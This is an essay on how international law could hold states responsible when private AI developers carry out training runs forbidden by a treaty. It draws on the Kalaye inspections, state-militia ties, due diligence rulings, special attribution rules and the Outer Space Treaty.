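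Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but refused to allow sampling until August. By then, the building had changed considerably since the inspectors' first visit, according to the IAEA's August report. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory. The Institute for Science and International Security says Iran removed equipment and moved internal walls to disguise what the site had been for.

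The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran blamed imported parts for the contamination, but in October it admitted testing centrifuges at Kalaye with 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas. It had earlier told inspectors that this gas had escaped through leaking valves.

The IAEA's November report lists the secret tests among Iran's own failures to report nuclear material, and also faults Iran for not providing design information on the testing facility at Kalaye. Iran's safeguards agreement covered nuclear material on its territory whoever held it, so the agency didn't need to decide whether the company was a state organ or had acted on the state's instructions. The UN Security Council also listed Kalaye by name when it imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006.

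The company therefore helped Iran hide the work for several years but didn't protect Iran from responsibility. During the dispute, it was useful mainly because inspectors had no ordinary right of access to a workshop with no declared nuclear material. This gave Iran about six months to change the building before anyone took samples. For an AI developer, six months might be enough to finish a training run and delete the records.

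### Why these cases leave the question open

No government in these cases relied on a company to escape legal responsibility. That could mean the fear that states will do so is exaggerated, and that governments breaking an arms control treaty care mostly about secrecy.

More likely, the treaties left little to gain from such a defence. The Biological Weapons Convention and Iran's safeguards agreement both covered work on a country's territory, whether or not the state did it. The Versailles ban covered any submarine built in Germany, so the German navy moved the work abroad. Governments seem to look for whatever gap a treaty leaves. If an AI treaty restricted only what states do and left attribution to the general law, work by private companies would be an obvious gap.

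The clearest examples of states benefiting from a narrow attribution rule still come from armed conflict, as when the United States avoided responsibility for the Contras' crimes. Single cases can't show how often states benefit this way or when governments are most tempted to try.

### Why governments keep militias at arm's length

Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2015), in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, studied the question statistically, using a database of 218 informal ties between governments and militias in more than 60 countries from 1981 to 2007. A tie counts as informal if the government doesn't officially acknowledge it. For example, reports from Sudan alleged that government helicopters were dropping supplies to the Janjaweed militia in Darfur, while the government said it was disarming the group.

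They argue that outsiders can hold a government to account only if they can find out what it has done and are willing to punish it. A government that nobody would punish can send its own soldiers, and one that is closely watched gains little from denying its links to a militia. Informal ties to militias should therefore be most common where a government fears punishment but outsiders can't easily see what it is doing.

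Carey and colleagues tested this domestically by comparing different kinds of government. They expected weak democracies to have the most informal ties, because voters there can punish leaders but the press is not free enough to expose everything. Weak democracies were about three times as likely as strong autocracies to have such ties, and 1.4 times as likely as strong democracies. In a simpler analysis, the difference between weak and strong democracies could have been due to chance.

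To measure the threat of punishment from abroad, they used aid from democracies, which might cut it off in response to abuses. They measured how well outsiders could see by the distance to the nearest democracy. In a country that already had some civil violence, more aid raised the estimated probability of an informal tie from about 20% to 40% close to a democracy, and from about 30% to more than 80% far from one. The last figure is uncertain, with a range from 50% to 90%.

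Aid from autocracies was associated with fewer informal ties. This supports the explanation and suggests that aid by itself is not the cause, because autocratic donors are unlikely to punish repression.

Civil unrest also explains part of the pattern, since a government fighting rebels may simply need more armed men. But 42% of the country-years with informal ties fell outside armed conflict. Carey and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 2001 and used it to predict which countries would have informal ties from 2002 to 2005. The model's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.10 for a model that relied mainly on unrest, wealth and population.

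This is fairly good evidence that some governments choose outsiders to avoid blame, but it has weaknesses. Distance is a crude measure of what outside observers can see, although a measure based on media access gave similar results. The database includes only ties that somebody discovered. Countries that receive a lot of aid also differ from others in many ways that a statistical model may not account for.

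Governments also use militias for reasons besides avoiding blame. Carey and Mitchell (2016) point out that militias often have better local intelligence than regular forces and can deploy faster. Governments likewise have good reasons, unrelated to treaties, to rely on AI companies.

The punishments in the 2015 study were mainly lost aid and lost votes, neither of which requires a legal finding. Militias helped governments by making the facts unclear, so the results are better evidence about concealment than about the attribution rule. But Carey and colleagues also argue that even a weak denial can be useful, because it only has to create some doubt. Russia, for example, denied controlling the Vostok Battalion in eastern Ukraine although media around the world had reported its support. Similarly, a country that didn't want to start a trade war over a forbidden training run might be glad to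 accept that a rogue company was to blame.

Denials don't always last. Carey and colleagues mention two Serbian security officials whom the Yugoslavia tribunal had acquitted of crimes by a Serbian militia. Appeal judges ordered a new trial in December 2015, and the officials were eventually convicted and sentenced to 15 years in prison. The convictions established individual criminal responsibility about three decades after the crimes.

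Carey and colleagues also conclude that threatening to punish governments can encourage them to use militias. In Kenya, after foreign donors pressed President Daniel arap Moi to legalise opposition parties in 1991, the government turned to hit squads and party youth wings to attack its critics. As with the oil companies and their contractors, heavier penalties may do little good until outsiders can see who is behind the work.

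### Which AI work a company could hide

A very large training run is hard to hide. A modern AI chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a data centre with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts. That is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, electricity companies know about the demand, and only a few firms make the most advanced chips.

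Seeing the building doesn't reveal what is happening inside it, however. A company could tell inspectors that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a new model. The inspectors would need access to records from the chips, much as the IAEA needed samples from Kalaye. They might find less evidence than the IAEA did, because a company can wipe its training records completely, while uranium particles remained in the Kalaye workshop after Iran had altered it.

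Smaller runs are much easier to conceal. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about two months. By the same calculation, those chips would have needed about 3 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre could supply without attracting attention. The most advanced models of 2026 need far more computing power, but the amount needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling.

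Algorithmic research helps reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that this requirement had halved about every eight months for language models. If that continued, performance that today requires four times the treaty's limit would be achievable within the limit in about 16 months. Researchers can test many of their ideas on small models first, which leaves few signs for outsiders to detect.

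A treaty that limits only computing power doesn't forbid this research. A government could openly pay a company to do it and, like the German navy with IvS, build up knowledge that it could use quickly if the treaty collapsed. A broader attribution rule would make no difference unless the treaty also restricted the research.

Stolen model weights would be even harder to trace. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a state intelligence service stole the weights, the theft would be an act of the state. But if a company then used them and presented the result as its own work, other countries might never learn of the theft. Using hackers outside the government would further separate the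 state from the theft, with the trade-offs that Canfil describes.

Attribution therefore matters most for large training runs, which outsiders are likely to discover and the government may need to disown. For small runs, algorithmic research and stolen weights, the first problem is detection. Drafters worried about states running prohibited development through firms could easily focus on improving the attribution rule when they needed better inspections.

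### The company's side of the bargain

In one respect, a state could run prohibited development through firms more easily with AI than with biological weapons. Hardly any company has a commercial reason to make weapons from plague, so a government that wants them has to organise and pay for the work. AI companies already want to train larger models, and some would do so immediately if the treaty allowed it. A government might encourage them enough just by delaying an inspection or giving a friendly speech.

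But a company that acts for its own reasons will pursue its own interests afterwards. It may want to sell the forbidden model to customers abroad, which would expose the run, or it may use the secret to demand that the state give it contracts or protect it from competitors. Carey and colleagues note the same danger with militias, which may have their own aims and betray the government that supports them. Janjaweed commanders, for instance, later described how the Sudanese government had sponsored and worked with them.

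The company's employees could also reveal the secret. A leading AI developer has many researchers who change jobs often, and some are foreign citizens or object strongly to dangerous work. The Soviet Union could stop most of its scientists from travelling, but Pasechnik still defected. A government with less power over its people would probably find the secret harder to keep, although it could reduce the risk by choosing a small company with few outsiders.

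The government will eventually want to use the model. If it publicly celebrates the model and takes over the project, the earlier training run could become an act of the state under Article 11, so the government takes less legal risk by using the model in secret. Use by the armed forces is certainly an act of the state, but a treaty that restricts only training might not forbid it.

So the government faces much the same trade-off that Canfil found with hackers. The most important countries probably have a few wealthy developers that share their government's fear of a foreign rival and would need little help.

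### When the government lets it happen

An obvious reply to the laundering argument is that if the treaty includes a duty to prevent forbidden work, a government breaches that duty by knowingly letting a company do the work. Diakonia explains that under humanitarian law a state is in breach if it knew or should have known of a real risk of violations under its control and didn't prevent them.

Eatwell would hold states responsible for complicity when they support armed groups, without loosening the test of control. This would build on existing duties not to encourage or facilitate certain acts. Applied to AI, the approach would shift attention from the company's training run to what officials did to help. Supplying chips or warning the company about an inspection, for example, is an act of the state whether or not the training run is.

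A government may still owe less for breaching a duty to prevent than for breaching the ban itself. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it didn't order Serbia to pay compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have stopped the killings. A government accused of failing to prevent a training run could similarly argue that the company would have gone ahead anyway.

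The reply is most convincing for the largest training runs. A government can hardly claim it didn't notice a company using as much electricity as a small city, particularly if it licensed the data centre and controls the import of chips. The reply is much less convincing for a small team working on algorithms or a stolen file on a private server, because officials may truthfully say they didn't know, or at least can't be shown to be lying.

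## What due diligence obligations ask of states and what they reward

A government that ignores a company's forbidden training run can break a duty to prevent it, even if the run is not an act of the state. How much the duty helps other countries depends on what it requires and which excuses it allows.

Due diligence obligations date back at least to the nineteenth century. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederate side in the American Civil War, although Britain was neutral. The American minister in London gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials reacted slowly, and the ship sailed before their order to stop it arrived. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to use due diligence over the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships. The tribunal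 held Britain responsible for its own officials' failures and didn't treat the shipyard's work as an act of the British state.

The two governments had agreed by treaty the year before that the tribunal would apply this standard. An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause, because no general duty of diligence covers everything that companies do. *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) explains that lawyers usually treat due diligence as part of particular obligations. The International Law Commission considered the concept while preparing the Articles on State Responsibility but included no provision on it in the final text. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that it could become a general rule of state responsibility. For now, a state with a complaint has to identify a specific obligation that the other state neglected.

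Three rulings explain most of what a due diligence obligation involves. *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, which covered the killing of more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), concerns companies that need a state's sponsorship to explore for minerals on the seabed outside any country's jurisdiction. In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but later courts tend to follow them.

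### What a state has to know

A duty to prevent harm begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. In the Bosnian case, the Court held that the leaders in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take Srebrenica. Bosnia didn't have to prove that the leaders knew a genocide was coming. To show that Serbia was an accomplice, Bosnia had to prove much more, and it failed to do so.

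The words "should have learned" are there to stop governments from deliberately staying ignorant. Even without them, a court can infer what a government knew. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on its coast. Because Albania controlled the territory and most of the evidence, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial proof. A country complaining about a secret training run could similarly point to the data centre's electricity use and chip imports.

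Due diligence also requires states to seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is, as the ICJ held in its climate opinion. ITLOS had already held that a state must take precautions when the evidence is incomplete but there are plausible indications of a risk. A government bound by a similar duty for AI could not excuse inaction by pointing out that experts disagree about whether a model might escape human control.

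### What a state has to be able to do

Serbia had no legal authority in Bosnia, so the Court considered how much influence Serbia had there. That influence depended on Serbia's distance from the events and on its political, military and financial links with the people responsible. The Court found that no other party to the Genocide Convention had as much influence over the Bosnian Serbs, and that Serbia had not shown that it took any steps to prevent the massacre.

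A government has far more power over a company on its own territory, because it can pass laws, cut off the electricity and arrest people. Influence matters more when the work takes place abroad. If a company trained a forbidden model in a foreign data centre, its home government might still have leverage through export licences or its power over the parent company. Under the Court's reasoning in the Bosnian case, a treaty duty to prevent such training could require that government to use its leverage, if the duty extended beyond its own territory.

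Courts differ on how much they expect of poorer states. The seabed chamber held that the general duty to supervise sponsored companies is the same for all sponsoring states. In *Deep Seabed Mining*, Poisel reads the opinion as setting the highest standards for every such state, whatever its finances. In its climate opinion, the ICJ treated a state's capabilities as a key factor and expected more of rich countries. But it also said that limited means could not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

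These positions are fairly close. The seabed chamber accepted that some specific duties, such as taking precautions, could be stricter for developed states, and that a state's actual scientific and technical ability is what counts. But the chamber's reason for insisting on equality matters a good deal for AI companies that can choose where to build.

### How much effort is enough

The seabed chamber described the duty as making the "best possible efforts" and doing "the utmost". A state can meet this duty and still fail to prevent a violation. The chamber explained that treaties use such duties where it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

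According to the ICJ, due diligence requires a state to have legislation, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, and to be vigilant enough to make the system work. The rules must cover both public and private operators. The state should use readily available technology that would reduce the risk, though its cost matters. Courts also consider current international standards, including non-binding ones. A voluntary standard for testing AI models could therefore affect what a court expects of governments that never formally accepted it.

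More dangerous activities require more care. The ICJ combines the probability of harm with its seriousness, so a small chance of a very great harm can justify a demanding standard. The chamber thought that looking for seabed minerals was generally less risky than exploring a deposit, and exploring less risky than extracting it. The standard also rises as scientists learn more. Under an AI treaty, inspections that were adequate for one year's models might be inadequate for the next year's, even if the treaty's text hadn't changed.

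In the Bosnian case the Court said that a state broke its duty only if it "manifestly" failed to take measures within its power, but in the climate opinion it called the standard "stringent". Its reason was specific to climate change, where the danger was "indisputably established", so the opinion doesn't mean that courts have become stricter about every risk. The Court relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. AI has no equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report*, which many governments support, records wide disagreement among experts about how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

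### When neglect becomes a breach

A government probably couldn't avoid a finding of breach by arguing that a company would have gone ahead anyway. The Court rejected a similar defence in the Bosnian case, partly because several states that each did their duty might together have prevented what none could have prevented alone. It still found Serbia in breach, but didn't order it to pay compensation because it was unclear what Serbia could have achieved.

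The chamber likewise held that a sponsoring state pays for damage by its contractor only if the state's own failure caused the damage, and that the complainant must prove that it did. For an AI disaster, a complainant would need to show that competent inspectors would have found the dangerous run and stopped it in time. That may be very hard if the company hid its activities well.

It is less clear whether neglect is a breach before anything goes wrong. The Court held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide only once genocide begins, which matches Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility. But in its climate opinion, it said that a state commits a wrongful act if it doesn't exercise due diligence, even if no damage results. The seabed chamber took a similar view of the general law, although the Law of the Sea Convention's own liability rule does require damage. The answer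 seems to depend on what each obligation requires of the state. For AI, this could decide whether other countries can complain about a government that has no inspectors before one of its companies trains a forbidden model, or only afterwards.

### Whether states already owe this duty for AI

If governments already have to regulate dangerous AI, some protection would exist even without a treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they do. Their argument has four steps:

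- there is some risk, of unknown size, that AI will cause human extinction;
- under the precautionary principle, states should not delay preventing serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain;
- this is a general principle of international law, so it extends beyond the environmental problems for which states developed it;
- together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI.

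The first step is easy to accept but may be too weak. Almost any powerful technology has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and states can't have a duty to regulate every remote possibility. The seabed chamber's "plausible indications" would be a better threshold, and AI probably meets it. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result isn't an estimate of probability, but it is reasonable evidence that the danger is more than science fiction. The ICJ considers probability and seriousness together, which also favours the argument because the harm would be so great.

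A duty is harder to derive from the precautionary principle. In the climate opinion, the Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules. On that view, precaution affects how careful a state must be once it has a duty to prevent something, but doesn't obviously create that duty. The seabed chamber saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, but it was discussing a treaty whose parties had already accepted duties to protect the marine environment.

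Any duty on states to prevent an AI catastrophe would therefore have to rest mainly on the right to life. Human rights courts require states to protect people from dangers created by private actors. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights said that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. That test would be hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is more helpful. It concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people two years after experts had warned the authorities. The same court held that states must regulate dangerous activities to protect the public in general. However, the experts had identified a known hazard at a particular place.

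Human rights treaties also mainly protect people in a state's own territory or under its jurisdiction. They might therefore be hard to invoke if a country's AI developer caused a disaster that killed only foreigners. This matters less for human extinction, the scenario that concerns Druzin and colleagues, because it would kill the country's own population too.

Another possible basis for a due diligence obligation is the ICJ's statement in the Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This rule extends beyond pollution and would cover some dangerous AI projects. But it applies only if the state knows about the acts, and a government that complained about a training run before the model had harmed anyone would have to explain which of its rights the run violated.

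There is a good case that states must pay attention to catastrophic risks from AI and take some reasonable steps against them, but only a weak case that they must do anything as specific as limiting computing power. A government could fund a testing institute, require companies to publish safety plans and plausibly say that it had met its duty, even if its rivals thought that only a halt to larger training runs would be enough.

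Enforcement would also be difficult. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty that protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it but doesn't allow individuals to bring complaints under it. An existing duty might therefore be most useful in negotiations, where governments could present an AI treaty as spelling out what they had already accepted.

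### What selling a developer would change

Due diligence gives a government much less reason to change who owns a developer, because the duty concerns the government's own conduct. In the climate opinion, some states argued that private companies' emissions could not be attributed to states. The Court answered that states have a duty to regulate private actors, that failing to do so is the state's own omission, and that the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise".

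The Law of the Sea Convention gives states the same duty over state enterprises and private companies. If an AI treaty did this, a government that sold its national champion would still have to supervise it just as carefully. In the invented example of a government choosing between labs, nominally private labs still had a small advantage under due diligence, but only because the state remained responsible for every breach by its own lab.

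A government that promotes a developer could also face a complaint about its own policies. The ICJ included fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences among the ways a state might fail to protect the climate. By analogy, if an AI treaty required governments to prevent unaudited runs, a government that paid for a company's data centre while exempting it from inspection could be in breach even if it owned no shares in the company.

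Due diligence still gives governments some reason to keep their distance from AI labs. In the Bosnian case, the Court expected more of Serbia because of its close links with the Bosnian Serbs. A government that can appoint a lab's managers or veto its projects has more ways to prevent a forbidden run, so a court may ask why it didn't use them. Giving up those powers over a domestic lab would do little to lower a court's expectations, because the government could still regulate the lab by law. It might make more difference with a foreign lab. If a sovereign wealth fund's board seat is its government's only influence over a foreign developer, giving up the seat removes most of what a court could expect that government to do.

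### Ignorance, weak regulators and paper compliance

Suppose one government employs 50 specialists to examine large training runs, and another employs none. The specialists warn that a company seems to be hiding a run, and their government waits a month before acting. Their warning is now the best evidence that the government neglected its duty, while the government without specialists has no such warning on file. The firms Arlen describes faced a similar problem when monitoring their employees produced evidence against the firms themselves.

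The duty to seek information is supposed to stop states from avoiding responsibility by staying ignorant, and for a very large data centre it probably would. It's less effective for small training runs and algorithmic research, where a court might accept that even a competent government would have missed the signs. The International Court of Justice has said that a state without the resources to obtain scientific information, or to act on it properly, may not be in breach if it takes no preventive measures. That is fair to a poor country facing a danger it did little to create, but it could reward a country that deliberately kept its regulator small.

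Companies might then look for such countries. The seabed chamber foresaw that if poorer states had lighter duties, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there and obtain sponsorship "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". It warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", a reference to the flags of convenience that shipowners use.

ASIL (2011), a briefing from the American Society of International Law, describes how two small Pacific states, Nauru and Tonga, were each sponsoring a commercial company when Nauru asked the International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining of the international seabed, to seek an advisory opinion. In April 2025 The Metals Company, the Canadian firm that owns Nauru's contractor, found another way around the system by applying through an American subsidiary to mine under US law. The United States has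 never joined the convention, so the chamber's equal standard for sponsoring states didn't apply to it.

AI developers have similar choices. A company could train its models wherever electricity is cheap and inspectors are few, or in a country outside the treaty. For countries inside the treaty, the seabed chamber's approach seems better suited to AI than one that adjusts the duty to each state's means. A government can choose whether to host a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and if it can't inspect one, it can refuse permission to build it. The *Alabama* tribunal was similarly strict when it refused to let Britain blame its failure on the weakness of its own laws.

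Both courts said that a government does not do enough if it adopts good laws but barely enforces them, and the seabed chamber suggested mechanisms for active supervision. The chamber also held that a sponsoring state cannot meet its duty merely by signing a contract with its company. One reason was that such contracts may be secret, so outsiders would struggle to check whether the state had met its duty.

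In 2026, the US government worked out a voluntary framework for AI developers but didn't publish it. By this reasoning, if the United States had a treaty duty like the one in the seabed convention, an unpublished, voluntary arrangement would be poor evidence that it was meeting that duty, however well the framework worked.

Judges are cautious about going further. The chamber let each state choose its own measures, as long as they were reasonable, not arbitrary, and taken in good faith. A government that wanted a forbidden run could exploit this discretion by staging sham inspections. A court would see laws, a budget and a record of visits, and would need an inspector's testimony or some access of its own to discover that the inspections were a sham.

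### When a careful government has a disaster

Damage can go uncompensated even when a state supervises its contractor honestly. In the seabed proceedings, the chamber concluded that a sponsoring state owes nothing if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures, even if its contractor goes bankrupt. The chamber rejected some states' argument that a sponsoring state should pay whatever its contractor could not, as well as the argument that sponsoring states were strictly liable. It suggested that the seabed authority might set up a trust fund to cover the loss.

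A fund that governments pay into could help after a moderately serious AI accident, such as a model disabling another country's hospitals for a week, but not after an irreversible catastrophe. It could also make governments less worried about accidents, unless each government's contribution depended on how much dangerous work it allowed.

A bigger concern is that a duty to supervise each project carefully does not limit how many projects there are. Suppose that every large training run, even under excellent supervision, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If ten countries each allow one, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%, even if all ten fulfil their duty. Arlen and Kraakman saw the same weakness in rules that excuse careful firms. The ICJ said that states must consider the cumulative effect of activities that look harmless on their own, but it was discussing greenhouse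 gases, which scientists can measure and add up. A treaty meant to reduce the number of dangerous runs has to forbid or cap them.

Due diligence is therefore the wrong standard for some risks, however well governments apply it. It makes more sense where supervision can reduce the risk to a level that other countries would accept.

### When neglect is the wrong description

Defenders of narrow attribution often reply that even when harmful conduct isn't attributed to a state, the state can still be responsible for failing to protect others from it. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, objects that duties to protect don't cover every situation, particularly outside a state's own territory. Varga adds that when a state was actively involved, holding it responsible only for failing to prevent the harm understates what it did.

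Varga mentions the vigilante groups that fought Boko Haram in Nigeria. They organised themselves at first, but the government later armed, equipped and trained them, and the army sometimes deployed alongside them. Reports of killings and torture followed. If a court found only that Nigeria had failed to restrain these groups, its finding would not account for the weapons and the joint deployments. But if it attributed everything they did to Nigeria, it might hold the state responsible for acts they had not committed on its behalf.

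Whether a state is held responsible for a violation itself or for failing to prevent it can affect both its reputation and how much it owes. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some tribunals treated a state that failed to prevent or punish a crime as an accomplice, and based compensation on the harm the criminal had done. They began to abandon this approach after the *Janes* case of 1925. A man had shot an American mine manager in Mexico, and the United States claimed $25,000 because the Mexican authorities had failed to catch him. The tribunal awarded $12,000 for the authorities' own failure. Varga also notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has awarded significantly different damages depending on whether a state violated rights itself or failed to protect them.

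A government might supply an AI company with restricted chips, warn it of inspections and share stolen research with it, all without directing the forbidden training run. If a court found only that the government's supervision was inadequate, it would be treating that government like one whose overworked inspectors missed something. Other countries might then find it harder to justify strong countermeasures, because proportionality depends partly on how serious the breach was. A government that expected this could decide to accept a finding of neglect in order to get the model.

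Varga, like Eatwell, would fill the gap with a rule against complicity. But complicity normally depends on someone else's wrongful act, and a treaty between states doesn't bind the company. Varga thinks courts could assess the state's assistance without deciding whether the private actor broke international law. They would still have to identify what the state had contributed to. That should be manageable under an AI treaty, because the treaty would define the forbidden run, but officials would probably have to know what they were helping for the state to be complicit. The duty to prevent remains useful where nobody can prove that they knew.

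### Making diligence checkable

Many of these weaknesses come from asking a court to judge a government's overall effort. Treaties can also impose specific duties that are easier to check. The seabed chamber called these "direct obligations". They include helping the seabed authority supervise contractors and making sure victims of pollution can seek compensation. A state that breaks one of these obligations can't use the exemption for careful sponsors to avoid liability for the resulting damage.

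For AI, governments could promise to license every training run above the threshold, report the licences to the other parties and admit inspectors to the data centres. Governments would then find it harder to plead ignorance, because one that had never asked what a large data centre was doing would already be in breach. A fixed minimum number of inspections would apply to weak regulators as well as strong ones. Other countries could compare the reports with satellite images and chip sales.

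A case about pulp mills shows why duties to inform and negotiate are easier to enforce than a duty to prevent harm. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two foreign-owned mills on the river between them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina and negotiate before authorising the mills. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had neglected its duty to prevent pollution. It was much easier to establish whether Uruguay had sent the information in time than to decide whether its environmental regulation was good enough.

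The same case also shows that a state may face little penalty for a procedural breach. The Court considered its finding of a breach a sufficient remedy, and the one mill that had been built kept operating. A government that highly valued a forbidden model would readily accept a similar judgment for a late report. The parties would need to agree on stronger consequences, such as suspending a country's chip imports until it let inspectors in.

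Specific duties can also encourage governments to do only what the treaty counts. If the treaty required 12 inspections a year, a government could comply by carrying out 12 poor ones. International inspectors would help because they don't depend on the government for their jobs, but they would still need the right to examine records from the chips.

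## Treaty clauses that do not depend on who owns the developer

Registers and inspections make it easier to check how well a government supervises its companies, but they don't settle who has broken the treaty when a company trains a forbidden model anyway. Drafters can settle this in advance with a clause that applies in the same way whoever owns the company. The clause could count every large training run as the conduct of the state where it takes place, or it could leave the rules on attribution unchanged and oblige each state to stop everyone within its reach from carrying out such a run.

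### What makes an attribution rule special

Article 55 lets the parties to a treaty replace the general rules on attribution, but courts are reluctant to find that they have done so. In the Bosnian case, Bosnia argued for a looser test of control on the ground that genocide consists of many separate acts. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that the rules on attribution stay the same whatever the wrongful act, unless there is a "clearly expressed" special rule.

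Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, looked for special rules of attribution in several branches of law, including human rights and the law of armed conflict, and knows of no treaty that states one clearly. The International Law Commission also struggled to find an example. It suggested the Convention against Torture, which covers torture only if a public official is involved, at least by acquiescing in it. Milanovic replies that this requirement only defines torture. A clause making states responsible for any torture in which their officials acquiesced would be a special rule, because under the general law acquiescence is not enough for attribution.

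The same test applies to AI. A treaty clause that forbids parties to permit unaudited training runs creates a duty for governments but leaves the rules of attribution unchanged. A clause that treats any run above the threshold as the conduct of the state where it takes place creates a special rule of attribution.

Special rules can also narrow attribution. Tribunals have held that the chapters on state enterprises in some trade agreements do this. A government that wanted to protect its national AI champion could ask for a clause exempting the company.

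Milanovic thinks special rules are rarely a good idea. If the usual test of control is too hard to meet, it is too hard in every field, and changing it in only one can produce odd results. Suppose a company's forbidden training run also polluted a river that two countries share. The run might count as the state's conduct under the AI treaty while the pollution counted as private conduct under a treaty on the river, even though the company's relationship with its government was the same in both cases.

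Milanovic also argues that special attribution rules are usually unnecessary, because a treaty can oblige states to prevent private wrongdoing. He makes an exception where such duties are missing or too weak. This is a good argument for adding a duty before changing the attribution rules. But if negotiators want a government to be responsible even when it was careful and a company deceived it, they need either an obligation of result or a special attribution rule.

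### Space companies and their governments

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is the best-known clause that seems to make states responsible for private companies. It came out of a Cold War disagreement. The Soviet Union wanted to keep companies out of space, and a draft declaration it submitted in 1962 would have reserved all space activities "solely and exclusively" for states, as the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962) records. The United States expected companies to play a large part. According to The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017), the two sides agreed that companies could operate in space if the state that authorised them took responsibility. The final text was largely Soviet, and the American delegate asked only for a small change of wording.

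Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. States must ensure that these activities comply with the treaty. The activities of non-governmental entities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

Most space lawyers think "national activities" include whatever a country's companies do in space. On that reading, a complaining state doesn't have to show that the government owned or directed the company. In December 2021, China told the United Nations that satellites from SpaceX's Starlink network had twice come close to its space station that year. It reminded other countries that Article VI makes states responsible for non-governmental activities. The United States replied that the risk of collision had been too low to call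 for an emergency warning.

A minority of lawyers read the clause more narrowly. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025) reports that Curtis Schmeichel takes "national activities" to mean activities of the nation, which would cover a company only if its conduct were attributable to the state under the general law. Steven Bartz adds that the sentence on authorisation and supervision leaves out the word "national". States would then have to license and supervise private missions without being responsible for them. Only "national activities" have to comply with the treaty, so on this reading a purely private mission might not have to, and commercial providers now account for 70% of launches.

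The main argument for the majority reading is that the reference to non-governmental entities would otherwise add nothing, because the general law already covered companies acting for the state. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since treaties often repeat existing law. Milanovic lists Article VI only as a possible special rule.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, both readings should lead to similar results. A state can't lawfully authorise a company to test weapons on the Moon, because the treaty forbids such tests. If the state failed to notice the tests, other countries would accuse it of poor supervision. The readings probably do agree in most cases, but if a company deceived a careful regulator, the majority reading would still make the state responsible, while the narrower one might not. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would care a great deal about that case, so they would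 be unwise to copy the words "national activities" without defining them.

### Licences, insurance and lenient countries

Governments that are responsible for what companies do have a reason to license them. Dempsey explains in *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities* that a growing number of states have passed space laws, partly to meet their international obligations and partly to protect their treasuries from claims. A United Nations compilation of these laws (2025) includes countries with very small space industries, such as Armenia, which passed its law in 2020. New Zealand requires its nationals to get a licence even when they launch from another country.

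Some of the financial risk comes from a separate treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972. A state that launches an object, arranges the launch or provides the launch site must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Governments commonly require launch companies to buy insurance, which passes much of the cost back to the company. Governments couldn't pass on the cost of the worst AI accidents this way, because the damage wouldn't be insurable.

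In December 2017 the US communications regulator refused to approve four satellites from the American start-up Swarm Technologies because it feared they were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket the following month anyway. On the majority reading, the United States was responsible for the satellites even though its own regulator had refused to approve them. They caused no damage, and Swarm later settled with the regulator for a $900,000 penalty. The case resembles a secret training run by a company whose government had refused permission.

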